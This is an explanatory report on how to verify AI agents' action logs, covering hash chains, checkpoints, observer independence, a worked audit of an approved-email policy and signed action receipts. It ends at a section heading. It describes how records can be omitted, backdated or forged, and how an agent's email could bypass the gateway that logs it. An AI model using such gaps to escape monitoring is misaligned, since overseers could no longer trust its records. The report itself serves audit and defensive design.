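# Independence of corroborating observers in verifying AI system logs

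## Who writes an AI system's log, and what a second record must add

A log is a file in which a computer system records, as it runs, what it did and when. Engineers read logs to find faults. After a complaint, auditors, customers and courts read them to establish what happened. This use has become more important with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in the preprint *Auditable Agents* that agents now delete files, send messages and issue payments, so their failures have effects well beyond a bad answer on a screen.

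Usually the company that runs an agent also produces the log of what the agent did. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026, preprint), current monitoring tools assume that a single party both produces and reads the data. This arrangement works for debugging, but in a dispute it means that the main evidence comes from the party whose conduct is in question. Legislators have started to demand logs, but according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026, preprint), Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A second record can help if it comes from someone else, but it is hard to decide how separate that party has to be.

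### One payment and the places that could record it

Take a firm whose agent pays supplier invoices. An invoice for €4,200 arrives.

The language model reads its input and outputs a line of structured text naming a payment tool, the payee and the amount. No money has moved yet, and the model itself stores no record. If an outside company hosts the model, that company may have a copy of the request, but it can't see what happened afterward.

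The text goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. "The agent's log" is in practice the harness's log, and any event the harness doesn't record is missing from it. Because the firm controls the harness, the firm is the issuer, the party that produces the record and usually signs it.

A careful firm puts an enforcement point, which is a gateway or proxy, between the harness and the outside world. It allows or blocks each action under a policy, which might allow payments below €5,000 to payees on an approved list. The gateway can log each request that reaches it and the decision it makes.

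The bank acts last, moving the money and entering the transfer in its own ledger, as it would for any other customer. The ledger holds the payee, amount, time and account, but nothing about the invoice, the spending policy or whether a manager had agreed.

The gateway and the bank are both observers of the request, meaning that each records an event it did not perform. The verifier is the person or program that later compares the records, without having been present. Payments are easier to verify than most agent actions because banks already keep ledgers. By contrast, if the agent deletes a file on the firm's own server, the deletion may leave no trace anywhere else. Zhao and colleagues observe that an agent's log has no independent counterpart by default, so someone has to arrange for one.

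### Hashes, signatures, chains and checkpoints

Much of the discussion of trustworthy logs relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing €4,200 to €4,300 in the data gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data that have the same fingerprint if the hash function is sound.

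A digital signature uses a pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not who had the key or whether the bytes describe anything that happened. A receipt is a signed record of one action, or of one decision to allow or deny an action.

In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so entry 43 contains the hash of entry 42. If the firm edits the amount in entry 42, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 43, and a verifier who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the edit, the firm must also recompute every later entry, which is easy for anyone who holds the whole file and any keys used to sign it.

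A checkpoint makes a rebuilt chain detectable by recording the number of entries in the log and the hash at its head at one moment. If the bank's auditor stored Friday's checkpoint, a chain that the firm rebuilds on Monday will not match it. This protection depends entirely on who stored the checkpoint. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a profile of an open-source logging package for agents, notes that checkpoints kept by the operator prove something to the operator but nothing to its customers.

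### Unchanged, complete and true

Suppose an auditor receives the firm's log for June, and every hash and signature in it verifies. The auditor still has to ask whether anyone changed the entries after committing them, whether anything is missing, and whether the entries were true when the harness wrote them.

The first of these concerns integrity, and most research on secure logging has addressed it. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, in a 1997 technical report, and Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, sought to protect what an honest machine had logged before an intruder captured it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, instead assumed that the logger is untrusted from the first entry. This logger is the log's sole author and signer, and it must keep proving to outside auditors that its latest checkpoint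 extends the earlier ones.

Schneier and Kelsey's machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key after every entry and erases the old value, so an intruder who arrives after entry 500 cannot recover the earlier key and forge entry 499. But an operator who has controlled the machine since the first day could keep the old keys. Crosby and Wallach's untrusted logger is therefore the closer model of a firm that logs its own agent. Their design still assumes that separate clients send events to the logger and pass its signed commitments on to auditors. An agent's harness both generates and stores the events, so no outsider can notice that an entry was never logged.

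Cryptography applied to the firm's own entries does not show whether the log is complete. If the harness sent a second payment of €900 by a route that skips the logging code, the chain would still be valid, because there was never an entry to remove. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a recorder that chains its entries and publishes fingerprints of them on a blockchain. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork. But they explicitly exclude completeness from its goals, because the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

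A log entry can be chained and signed correctly and still be false. For example, the harness may write "approved by the finance manager" beside a payment that no manager ever saw. Schneier and Kelsey concede in an earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, that once an attacker controls the logging machine, it will write whatever the attacker wants, and no security measure can protect those later entries. Security measures also can't prevent false entries caused by a deceptive operator or a bug in the harness.

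Nian and colleagues propose a scale for grading evidence that rises from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained records, to signed ones. The scale measures integrity, which is easy to mistake for completeness. A log can reach the top grade and still omit the €900 payment. Nian and colleagues treat coverage separately, as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, but computing it requires a count of all relevant actions, which has to come from outside the log.

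Financial auditors have long checked a firm's own records against outside ones. International auditing standards distinguish occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents. To test completeness, auditors start from an outside source and trace it into the books. A verifier who has the bank's ledger, for example, can compare it with the firm's log in both directions. A payment that appears only in the log may never have happened, or may have gone through another bank. One that appears only in the ledger suggests an omission from the log. Without the ledger, the verifier can make neither check. Zhao and colleagues argue this by comparing two possible histories, one with an unlogged violation and one without. If both leave the same records, no sound rule that uses only those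 records can give them different verdicts.

### Who counts as independent

In this report, an observer is independent if neither the issuer nor the enforcement point can write, alter, suppress or dictate its record. This definition is the report's own synthesis and has no official standing. Suppressing a record includes deleting it or switching off the recorder, even temporarily. The issuer dictates a record when the observer faithfully copies whatever the issuer sends.

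The closest published concept is the "independent writer" of Zhao and colleagues, which is outside the audited party's control and accurately records what passes through it. The working definition does not require accuracy, because a bank can be wholly independent of the firm and still make a clerical error. The definitions also differ on who belongs to the audited party. Zhao and colleagues include only the agent and the team that runs it, so a mail gateway run by another team in the same firm counts as independent. That may satisfy an internal auditor, but a supplier in a dispute with the firm has little reason to accept it, since both teams answer to the same management.

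Separate legal entities are no guarantee either. An observer can depend on the party it checks in at least five ways.

| What to ask about the observer | What the checked party could do if the answer is "we do" or "from us" |
|---|---|
| Who holds its signing key? | Produce records in the observer's name |
| Who administers its machine? | Stop the recorder, or change what it writes before it signs |
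| Where do its data come from? | Feed it partial or false data, which it then records faithfully |
| Who stores its output? | Delete entries, or withhold them from the verifier |
| Who appoints and pays it? | Narrow its task, or replace it after an unwelcome finding |

The data row is the easiest to overlook. Halo-record, the package that Help Net Security profiled, can take in records from agent frameworks and gateway logs, so a firm can use tools it already runs. But a second file copied from the harness's output will also lack anything the harness omitted, no matter which key signs it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two checks fail together because they share a component, a controller or a data source.

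System administrators had a remedy for log tampering before AI agents existed. If a machine immediately sends each log entry to a second machine that someone else controls, taking over the first machine later doesn't let an attacker change the entries already sent. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, since paper is hard to edit remotely. But a printer can't prevent or detect entries that were already false when printed.

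Even elaborate designs have trouble with storage. For each batch of log entries, Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a 32-byte fingerprint and a pointer to the previous one on the blockchain. They keep the entries elsewhere and acknowledge that making them available requires a separate arrangement. If the operator loses the entries or refuses to hand them over, the verifier has a permanent public fingerprint but no entries to check against it.

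On appointment and pay, Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that a vendor who hands over its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". He intends to fund his work with a hosted service that would store checkpoints outside the operator's control, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound. If vendors end up paying for the service, though, the last row of the table will also apply to it. Zhao and colleagues do not address auditor independence, which they treat as a matter for professional engagements.

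How many of the five dependencies a verifier should tolerate depends on who the verifier is. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for a firm's internal audit, and that two companies that have already agreed on an auditor can use an outside log or a timestamping service. They reserve the blockchain, which is part of their proposed design, for parties who never agreed on whom to trust. These recommendations seem reasonable for integrity, but they don't address the data row, because a blockchain can store the fingerprint of a false entry as easily as that of a true one.

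### When the enforcement point keeps the log

An observer that is independent only of the issuer can provide useful corroboration, though that independence may not always be sufficient. Suppose the firm rents its payment gateway from a security vendor, which holds its own keys, runs its own servers and takes no instructions about individual entries. The firm cannot alter the gateway's log, so the log is useful corroboration of whether the firm's agent requested a particular payment.

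The gateway's log is a self-report on whether the gateway checked every payment against the right policy. If the gateway had loaded last year's list of approved payees, its log will still contain correctly signed entries showing that each payment passed. A bug that lets payments in foreign currency skip the check may well keep them out of the log too, because the same software does both jobs. The vendor also has a reason to prefer a log that shows its product worked.

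Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a firewall for agents that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The same path through the software produces signed, hash-chained records. The results support the claim that such records can be made with little delay. The tests did not cover whether the records would expose a failure of Aegis itself, and a component's own log is a poor way to detect its failures. The bank's ledger is better for this purpose, at least for payments that went through and should not have.

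An enforcement point's log can be valuable even though it isn't independent, because the enforcement point can observe an action in time to stop it and can record things that no outside party ever learns. A blocked payment never reaches the bank, so the gateway's log may be the only record that the agent tried to make it. A verifier who discarded that log for lacking independence would lose the evidence of the attempt. It is more sensible to keep the log and state exactly what other records corroborate. If the payment is missing from the bank's ledger, that confirms the money did not leave through that bank, but not whether the gateway stopped the payment or the agent never requested it.

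## One claim checked against three records: the approved-email example

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of a firm whose agent can read the folder for one legal matter, summarize it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues work out which records could confirm or refute such a statement, and what an auditor may conclude when several logs agree, disagree or are missing. They constructed the records for teaching and did not run an agent, so the example can't show how often real logs fail.

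### From a promise to a checkable claim

The firm's sentence leaves open what counts as approval, which months it covers and where an approval would be recorded. Zhao and colleagues propose a definition under which a claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records with a named writer for each, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The definition adapts ISAE 3000, an international standard under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before they accept an assurance engagement. Both sides should settle all this before anyone opens a log, so that the firm can't pick whichever meaning of "approves" fits the logs.

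The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy relies on the firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, called grants, to software. Each email must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the hash of its attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email went out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

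This is much narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval by arguing that confirming every action separately may invite automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine proposes without properly checking it. That may be right, but a client who heard only the original sentence would probably not expect batch approval.

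Three records are relevant to the claim. The operator supplies the agent's log, which is signed and hash-chained, though nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of it. The identity team exports the authorization server's log of grants. The IT department exports the mail gateway's delivery log. Every external email must pass through the gateway, which computes the hash of each attachment itself.

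An auditor can reach one of three verdicts. "Supported" requires evidence that the records captured every email in scope and that each one conformed. "Contradicted" requires records that establish a violation by at least one authenticated email in scope. If the violation is something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the record that would have settled the matter. Nian and colleagues had already used "undecidable" for judgments about a single action. A claim about a whole month is harder to support, because the auditor also needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

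### The evidence, email by email

Suppose the auditor first receives only the agent's configuration. It lists an email tool with no limit on recipients and an approval step that is switched on. The agent could therefore email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration contains no emails, so the auditor can't tell from it whether the March claim is true. A buyer who has seen only a demonstration of the approval feature is in much the same position.

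The logs for email tx-19, sent on 4 March, are as strong as this kind of evidence can be. At 10:02:11 the authorization server recorded that user Alvarez approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment hash. The agent's log entry three seconds later cites that grant. At 10:02:15 the gateway recorded delivery to the same recipient and computed a matching attachment hash. This email met P-7. To extend the finding to the rest of March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery that month in the same way.

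On 6 March the agent sent email tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway delivered it. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under Alvarez's account but names no grant. The server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers the email. This single email contradicts the March claim. P-7 requires a grant, and the agent's log has only a confirmation written by the agent's own interface, although Alvarez may well have clicked "yes" and meant it.

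Draft internet standards make the same distinction. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They want the agent to turn a confirmation into a request to the authorization server, which could then ask the user directly, for example through a notification on the user's phone. The server would then have its own record of the answer. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which Zhao and colleagues quote. Neither version creates a legal duty.

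The evidence for tx-31 is incomplete. The agent's entry doesn't list a grant and lacks a correlation identifier, the shared reference that links entries about one action across different logs. A storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour. No surviving record contains a grant, but one may have existed, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The auditor classifies the email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

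Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether an action complied, however many events the log holds. This can happen under current drafts. The minimum audit fields that Kasselman and colleagues list include a correlation identifier and the action requested, but not the recipient or an attachment hash. A firm could log everything on that list and still be unable to show that it followed P-7.

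In the last set of records, the agent's log verifies and contains three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that skips its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email. The case is still undecidable, because P-7 covers what the agent sent and nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

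In both this case and tx-23, the gateway shows a delivery and the server shows no grant, but the agent's log contains an entry only for tx-23, which identifies the sender. If the harness had left that entry out, tx-23 would have been undecidable too, so an operator with a worse log would have received a milder verdict. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the gateway record which client program sent each email. This would remove the advantage of having a worse log, provided that people and the agent can't use the same client credentials.

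### What the records can prove

In the formal argument, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It is assumed to sometimes leave out actions but never to record one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server run by other teams, are assumed to record accurately what passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their entries. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account holder is assumed to have given it, which excludes a stolen password or a colleague at an unlocked laptop. A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

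The rest follows from a lemma. A rule that uses only the records must give the same verdict for any two possible histories of March that leave identical records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, neither "supported" nor "contradicted" is right for both, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

One in-scope email sent without a grant is enough to contradict the claim. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an in-scope email, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. Independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents no actions, so the agent sent the email in every history that fits the records. Because the grant log is complete, the email had no grant in any of those histories and violated the policy in all of them, so the verdict "contradicted" can't be wrong.

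To support the claim, an auditor needs coverage, meaning independent records that would show any email the agent's log omits. Suppose every email in a history had a grant, and we add an email that had none. If the agent's log omits the added email and no independent record would have shown it, the records are unchanged but the claim is now false, so by the lemma the verdict is "undecidable". When such an email is always possible, as it is for an auditor who reads only the agent's log, the auditor can never return "supported".

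The same reasoning applies to authorization. Suppose only the agent's log shows that Alvarez approved an email. The log could look identical if nobody had approved anything, because under the model, the audited party can record a false approval even though it cannot invent an email. A grant log that omits a value the policy requires has a similar problem. If it names the recipient but not the attachment, Alvarez may have approved a different document. Even a complete grant shows only that a person approved those values, not that they read the attachment or understood what sending it would mean.

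Signatures, hash chains, and an outside party's checkpoints of the agent's log do not compensate for missing coverage. The signed entries are the same whether or not the extra email was sent, so the lemma applies again. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a log outside the harness revealed omissions that the harness's own hash chain missed.

This makes it much easier to contradict a claim than to support it. Suppose the gateway lists 200 deliveries for March. To contradict the claim, an auditor needs one delivery with no matching grant, evidence that the agent sent it, and a grant log that is complete for the time around it. To support the claim, the auditor must match all 200 to grants and have reason to believe there was no 201st. The auditor must also compare the gateway's log with the agent's in both directions, as with the bank's ledger and the firm's payments, to find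 any email missing from either one.

The corollaries give necessary conditions for support, but Zhao and colleagues add that meeting them may not be sufficient. Even if the records matched perfectly, an agent that could reach a webmail site, for example, might have sent a document without using the mail gateway. The gateway's log is complete evidence only if something else blocks such routes.

### When one management controls all three logs

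The identity team and the IT department answer to the same management as the team that runs the agent. This may not matter to the firm's own compliance officer, but it matters to a client who suspects the firm of leaking a document. As they stand, the proofs by Zhao and colleagues don't cover the client's situation.

They are easy to adapt, though. If the whole firm is treated as the audited party, no independent writer remains. The lemma still holds, since it applies to any set of records. The corollaries also hold, and they now rule out more. No sound rule can return "supported", even if all 200 deliveries look exactly like tx-19. The proof that one exception suffices fails, because it needs a grant log from which the audited party can't remove anything.

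| Email | Finding if the three writers are independent | What management could have done, or could still do |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Met P-7 | Create the grant afterward and give it a false time of 10:02:11 |
| tx-23 | Violated P-7 | Insert a backdated grant, or "lose" the server's log so that the email becomes undecidable |
| tx-31 | Undecidable | Destroy the log deliberately and blame the migration |
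| Fourth email | Undecidable | Delete the gateway's entry, so that both logs show three emails |

None of these steps requires breaking any cryptography. The firm holds the authorization server's signing key, so a backdated grant would carry a valid signature. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint about records of decisions, likewise says that a false record passes all of his own automated checks, and that only something outside the record can show that it is false. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. The survey was not specifically about agent logs, but it is a reason to take the last column of the table seriously.

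Contradictions are still fairly persuasive in practice without the proof. A firm rarely destroys a document that would clear it, so most readers will believe the firm's own logs when they show an unapproved email. But a firm that is blaming the vendor that sold it the agent may prefer that no grant turn up, since a grant would show that one of its managers approved the email. The auditor therefore has to ask what the firm gains from a missing record in each dispute.

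Separate teams are still worth having, even if the same company employs them. A bug that makes the harness drop every tenth entry won't make the gateway drop the same ones. An employee who wants to hide an email would have to persuade people in two other departments. Firms make fraud harder in a similar way by having one person approve a payment and another make it. These benefits shrink if the systems share infrastructure. If the gateway had stored its log on the same system as the authorization server, the migration that destroyed one log might have destroyed both.

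Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) acknowledge this limit in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual Internet-Draft that no IETF working group has adopted. In their design, users, agents and outside services each record their own behavior. But they describe a role as "a function, not a deployment unit", so one company may fill several roles, and a program hosting an agent may also record what the agent does. They warn that the recorder may then collude with the agent, and they suggest an independent recorder or registration in an outside log. They do not claim to solve the case in which one operator colludes across all the roles.

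Registration in an outside log would help the client with some of the rows in the table. If an outside party had stored a checkpoint of the grant log on the evening of 6 March, the client could detect a grant inserted two weeks later, because the log would no longer match the checkpoint. But the checkpoint would not expose a false grant that the firm had created that afternoon. To check the emails themselves, the client could ask the recipient, whose mail server may have kept a record of what arrived. Neither the firm's management nor its gateway controls that server.

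### Moving the check into the gateway

As a next step, Zhao and colleagues' worksheet advises the firm to have the gateway check each outgoing email against its grant before delivery. The gateway would compare the recipient and the attachment hash, and hold back any email that doesn't match. A working check would have stopped tx-23. This improves on the original arrangement, which only allowed an auditor to discover the leak afterward.

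It also turns the gateway from an observer into an enforcement point. An email without a grant was previously someone else's mistake, but delivering one is now the gateway's failure, so its log has the same weaknesses as the payment gateway's log.

The gateway's log can still corroborate that a delivery occurred. If it lists an email to the press address at 15:40, with a hash the gateway computed from the attachment, this is good evidence against an agent's log that omits the email. The gateway's team has nothing obvious to gain from inventing a delivery. The gateway's log is weaker evidence that no other delivery occurred, because one fault can let an email bypass both the check and the log.

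The log can't corroborate that the check worked. The gateway's software might verify the signature on a grant but fail to compare the attachment, or let emails through whenever the authorization server is slow to respond, and still log "grant valid". Nian and colleagues say that storing the policy decision beside each action makes compliance mechanically decidable. This holds only if the auditor can redo the decision from the recorded facts instead of just reading the gateway's recorded result.

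One way to make that possible is to keep the evidence the gateway relied on. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), a preprint, describes a hub that decides whether an agent may deploy new software. The agent must first collect signed statements from the code-testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner, all tied to the same request. The hub verifies the statements, applies its policy and stores the originals with its decision so that someone else can repeat the verification later. A mail gateway could do the same with grants. It should probably not store usable access tokens, since anyone who stole the log could try to use them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging only an identifier or a hash of each token. The auditor would then need to get the full grant from the authorization server, which is the better source anyway.

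How the gateway checks a grant also affects what other records exist. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a service can validate some tokens by itself but must call the authorization server about others. If the token is self-contained and signed, like those in the email case, the server has no record of the check. If the gateway has to call, the server can log the query and its answer. That log would show that the gateway queried the server about the grant for tx-19 before delivering the email, but not that it compared the attachment or acted on a refusal.

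Stored grants and query logs help only with emails that the gateway recorded. *Mandato* (2026), a preprint about a proxy that enforces signed mandates on agents' tool calls, argues that the proxy's log is complete because every call has to pass through the proxy and the tool servers accept no other connections. The argument is reasonable about routing, but a proxy can forward a call without logging it. Because the tool servers enforce the rule against other connections, their settings and connection logs are better evidence than the proxy's own log that nothing bypassed the proxy.

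To settle whether the email check worked, an auditor needs a record from beyond the gateway. The auditor could compare a list of the emails that recipients' mail servers accepted from the firm with the authorization server's grants. Any email in scope that arrived without a matching grant got past the check, whatever the gateway logged. Since no auditor will obtain such lists from every recipient, a practical substitute is to send test emails that have no grant, or the wrong attachment, to a mailbox the auditor controls. If one arrives, the check has failed. If none does, the auditor knows only that the check stopped those emails on that day, not that it stopped every unapproved email in March.

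## Signed action receipts: what a name, a label and a key prove

Some vendors propose that firms issue signed receipts for their agents' actions. Anyone who has the signer's public key can check a receipt without access to the firm's systems. If the firm in the payment example sends its supplier a receipt for the €4,200 invoice and the signature verifies, the supplier still has to find out who signed the receipt and whether the signer answers to the firm.

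Two Internet-Drafts from August 2026 define such receipts. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes a record of a single agent action. The draft builds on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in append-only logs. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a record of a decision to allow or deny an agent's tool call.

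Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has endorsed neither. Toraman has marked one for the Standards Track, but that records only the author's intention. Toraman is affiliated with NordenSoft and Farley with ScopeBlind, and both companies make software for issuing the receipts. Both drafts are nevertheless unusually frank about what a receipt can't show.

### One receipt, field by field

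In Toraman's format, the issuer fills in every field. For the invoice payment, a receipt might look like this.

| Field | What the firm might enter | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Format version, receipt identifier, time | The version, a serial name, "3 June, 14:05" | The format only, since the issuer picks the time |
| Tenant and chain | The customer account and the log that the receipt belongs to | Whether they are consistent with the other receipts in the chain |
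| Agent and model | "invoice-agent" and the model's name | Whether the agent may use this signing key, given a list of authorized keys; nothing about the model |
| Principal class | HUMAN, for a payment made on a person's authority | Whether the value is one of the four permitted |
| Action, risk class, reversibility | The payment tool, HIGH, not reversible | Permitted values and some contradictions |
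| Hash of the parameters | A fingerprint of the payee and amount | The format only, unless the issuer reveals the values and how it hashed them |
| Verdict and simulation marker | EXECUTED, not in a sandbox | Permitted values and some contradictions |
| Approval | A manager's name and a time | The format of the time |
| Governance mode and policy | "on", a rule's label, perhaps a hash of the policy | The format only, unless the issuer supplies the policy and its hashing method |
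| Sequence number and previous hash | 42, and the hash of receipt 41 | Whether the receipt fits the chain, given the earlier receipts |
| The receipt's own hash | A fingerprint of the other fields | Whether recomputing it gives the same value |
| Key identifier and signature | The name of a key, and a signature made with it | Whether the signature matches a public key that the verifier already trusts |

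The checks in the last three rows are strong. If someone without the key changes the manager's name, the hash and signature checks both fail. Most of the other checks test an entry's form, so a false entry in the right form passes them.

The receipt does not include the amount. To protect privacy, Toraman forbids issuers to include the inputs to a tool call and allows only a hash of them. Since anyone could hash a few thousand likely amounts and compare, the issuer may use a hash that also depends on a secret key. If it does, the supplier needs the firm's help to confirm that the receipt concerns €4,200.

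An EXECUTED verdict also doesn't prove that the action succeeded. It covers both actions that the issuer's software sent out and actions that it only attempted, and the bank may have refused the payment in either case. Farley makes the same point about "allow" decisions, which record only that an action was permitted.

Farley's sample receipt records an agent's attempt to delete a database. It contains the tool's name, the decision to deny the call and the reason for it, the agent's trust level, the level the policy required, a session identifier, a time and the issuer. Again, the signer fills in all of it. The policy fingerprint is easier to check than its counterpart in Toraman's format because Farley specifies exactly how to compute it, so anyone who has the published policy files can repeat the calculation. A match shows which policy the signer named, but a gateway could sign the fingerprint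 of this year's list of approved payees while still using last year's.

Even the simple checks can fail in practice. Toraman built five deliberately faulty receipts for a wire transfer with the highest ordinary risk class and ran each through five verification programs. One receipt marked the transfer as simulated, executed and outside any sandbox. Another was dated the 45th day of month 13. All 25 checks returned "valid", although the draft requires verifiers to reject all five receipts. An issuer could later choose whether to describe a transfer with such contradictory labels as real or as a rehearsal. Toraman reports that a fix is under way but hasn't published the scripts for this test, so outsiders can't simply rerun it. The fix will catch only receipts that contradict themselves. If an issuer consistently marks a real payment as simulated, no one can detect this from the receipt alone.

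### Who signed, and who approved

Toraman discusses the approval field, which contains a manager's name, in a subsection headed "Who signed is not who approved". The verification rules don't compare the name with a key, so a receipt that names someone who has never held a key verifies just like one that names the real approver. The issuer also chooses both the approval time and the receipt time, and the format allows the approval time to be later.

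Toraman writes that the issuer can't change the name afterward, because the signature covers it. This is true of any copy that has left the firm. An issuer that still has every copy and the key can sign a new receipt with a different name and rebuild the chain after it.

The evidence would be better if the manager's own device had signed a decision about this payment before it went out. A verifier could then check that a key enrolled for an approver had signed a decision tied to this action. But no check in the format shows that the manager was holding the device or read what was on the screen. If the firm enrolls the devices, it could also enroll one in the manager's name and give it to someone else. Toraman recommends a further safeguard, in which the issuing software refuses to produce a receipt unless the named approver matches the key that signed the approval. This may prevent mistakes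 inside the firm, but the receipt doesn't record the safeguard, so the supplier can't tell whether it was on.

Toraman also distinguishes three claims that people tend to read into a receipt. In the invoice example, these are that a manager approved this exact payment in advance, that the bank reported accepting it, and that the money reached the supplier. The receipt contains the approval only as the issuer's label and doesn't contain the other two. Issuers must not present a receipt as evidence of any of the three.

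A verifier must therefore check whether the artifact is valid, meaning that its signature, format and place in the chain are correct, and whether it is sufficient for what the reader wants to know. A valid receipt is sufficient if the supplier asks only whether the firm issued the record. If the supplier asks for independent proof of the outcome, Toraman requires a signed statement about the outcome from a separate organization. The receipt can't provide that proof because its issuer is the party whose account is in question.

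Toraman's draft mostly recommends this distinction without requiring it. The draft does not define a format for statements about outcomes, so it can't require verifiers to evaluate them. A program can conform to the draft and print only "valid", which a hurried reader may take to mean "paid".

### From a process name to attested code

Suppose the firm tells the supplier that three observers confirmed the payment. The observers are processes (running programs) called "gateway", "monitor" and "auditor". One operator started all three, but the supplier doesn't know this. The firm can offer increasingly strong evidence about what the auditor is, but each kind still requires the supplier to take something on trust.

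The process name is almost worthless as evidence, because whoever starts a process can call it anything. An entry signed "auditor" may not have come from an auditor.

A service label is a name that a deployment platform attaches to a program so that other programs can find it. The firm's engineers can use it to trace a record to the configuration that produced it, but the supplier must still take the firm's word for the label, since the operator edits the configuration. Receipts have the same weakness. Farley allows a receipt to name an outside authority behind a claim, such as a fund administrator, but warns that the signer controls this name too. Toraman adds that names aren't unique across issuers, so one firm's "auditor" may be unrelated to another's.

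If the auditor signs with its own key, the supplier can also tell when two receipts were signed with the same private key, because both verify under the same public key. This gives the auditor a continuous identity, so Farley describes an agent that presents a signed manifest with its public key as pseudonymous but consistent. But a computer can generate a new key pair in a fraction of a second, and the key doesn't show who generated it. Farley also forbids verifiers to rely on a key that arrives inside the receipt, unless a trusted source confirms it. A forger could write any receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Farley considers such a signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", since readers may take it for proof of origin.

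The supplier should therefore get the key from somewhere else, such as a registry or a certificate. Farley suggests that issuers publish their keys on their own websites. A certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain name. Either source can establish that a key belongs to the firm. But if the firm's website lists the keys of the gateway, the monitor and the auditor, the firm is vouching for all three, which gives the supplier reason to doubt that they are independent. The firm could hide the connection by registering three domains and obtaining a certificate for each. A registry that examined company documents would be harder to fool, but it might still list a subsidiary as a separate company, and its records would not show what the auditor had observed.

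Toraman's version of a registry is an identity manifest, which lists the keys that each agent may use. The operator vouches for the manifest, so it helps against an impostor but not against the operator. It also helps only if the software looks up the right key. A receipt can carry an inner signature from the agent and an outer one from whoever submits it. Toraman found that one part of the reference software checked the key behind the outer signature against the manifest. It accepted a receipt in the name of "alice" whose inner signature came from an unauthorized key, because the outer signature came from alice's authorized key. It also refused a genuine receipt from alice that an unrelated party had forwarded.

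Even a correct certificate provides no information about the program using the key. According to *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), an Internet-Draft on secure connections, a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs evidence of the code running on a machine, is meant to provide that information. RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine running the auditor. Its processor hashes the software loaded into protected memory and signs the result with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The signed evidence can also cover the auditor's newly generated public key. The verifier checks the chip maker's signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. It sends its findings to the relying party, here the supplier, which decides whether to trust the auditor's key.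 The RFC's verifier checks the machine, so someone else must still check the log.

### TRACE and the limits of attestation

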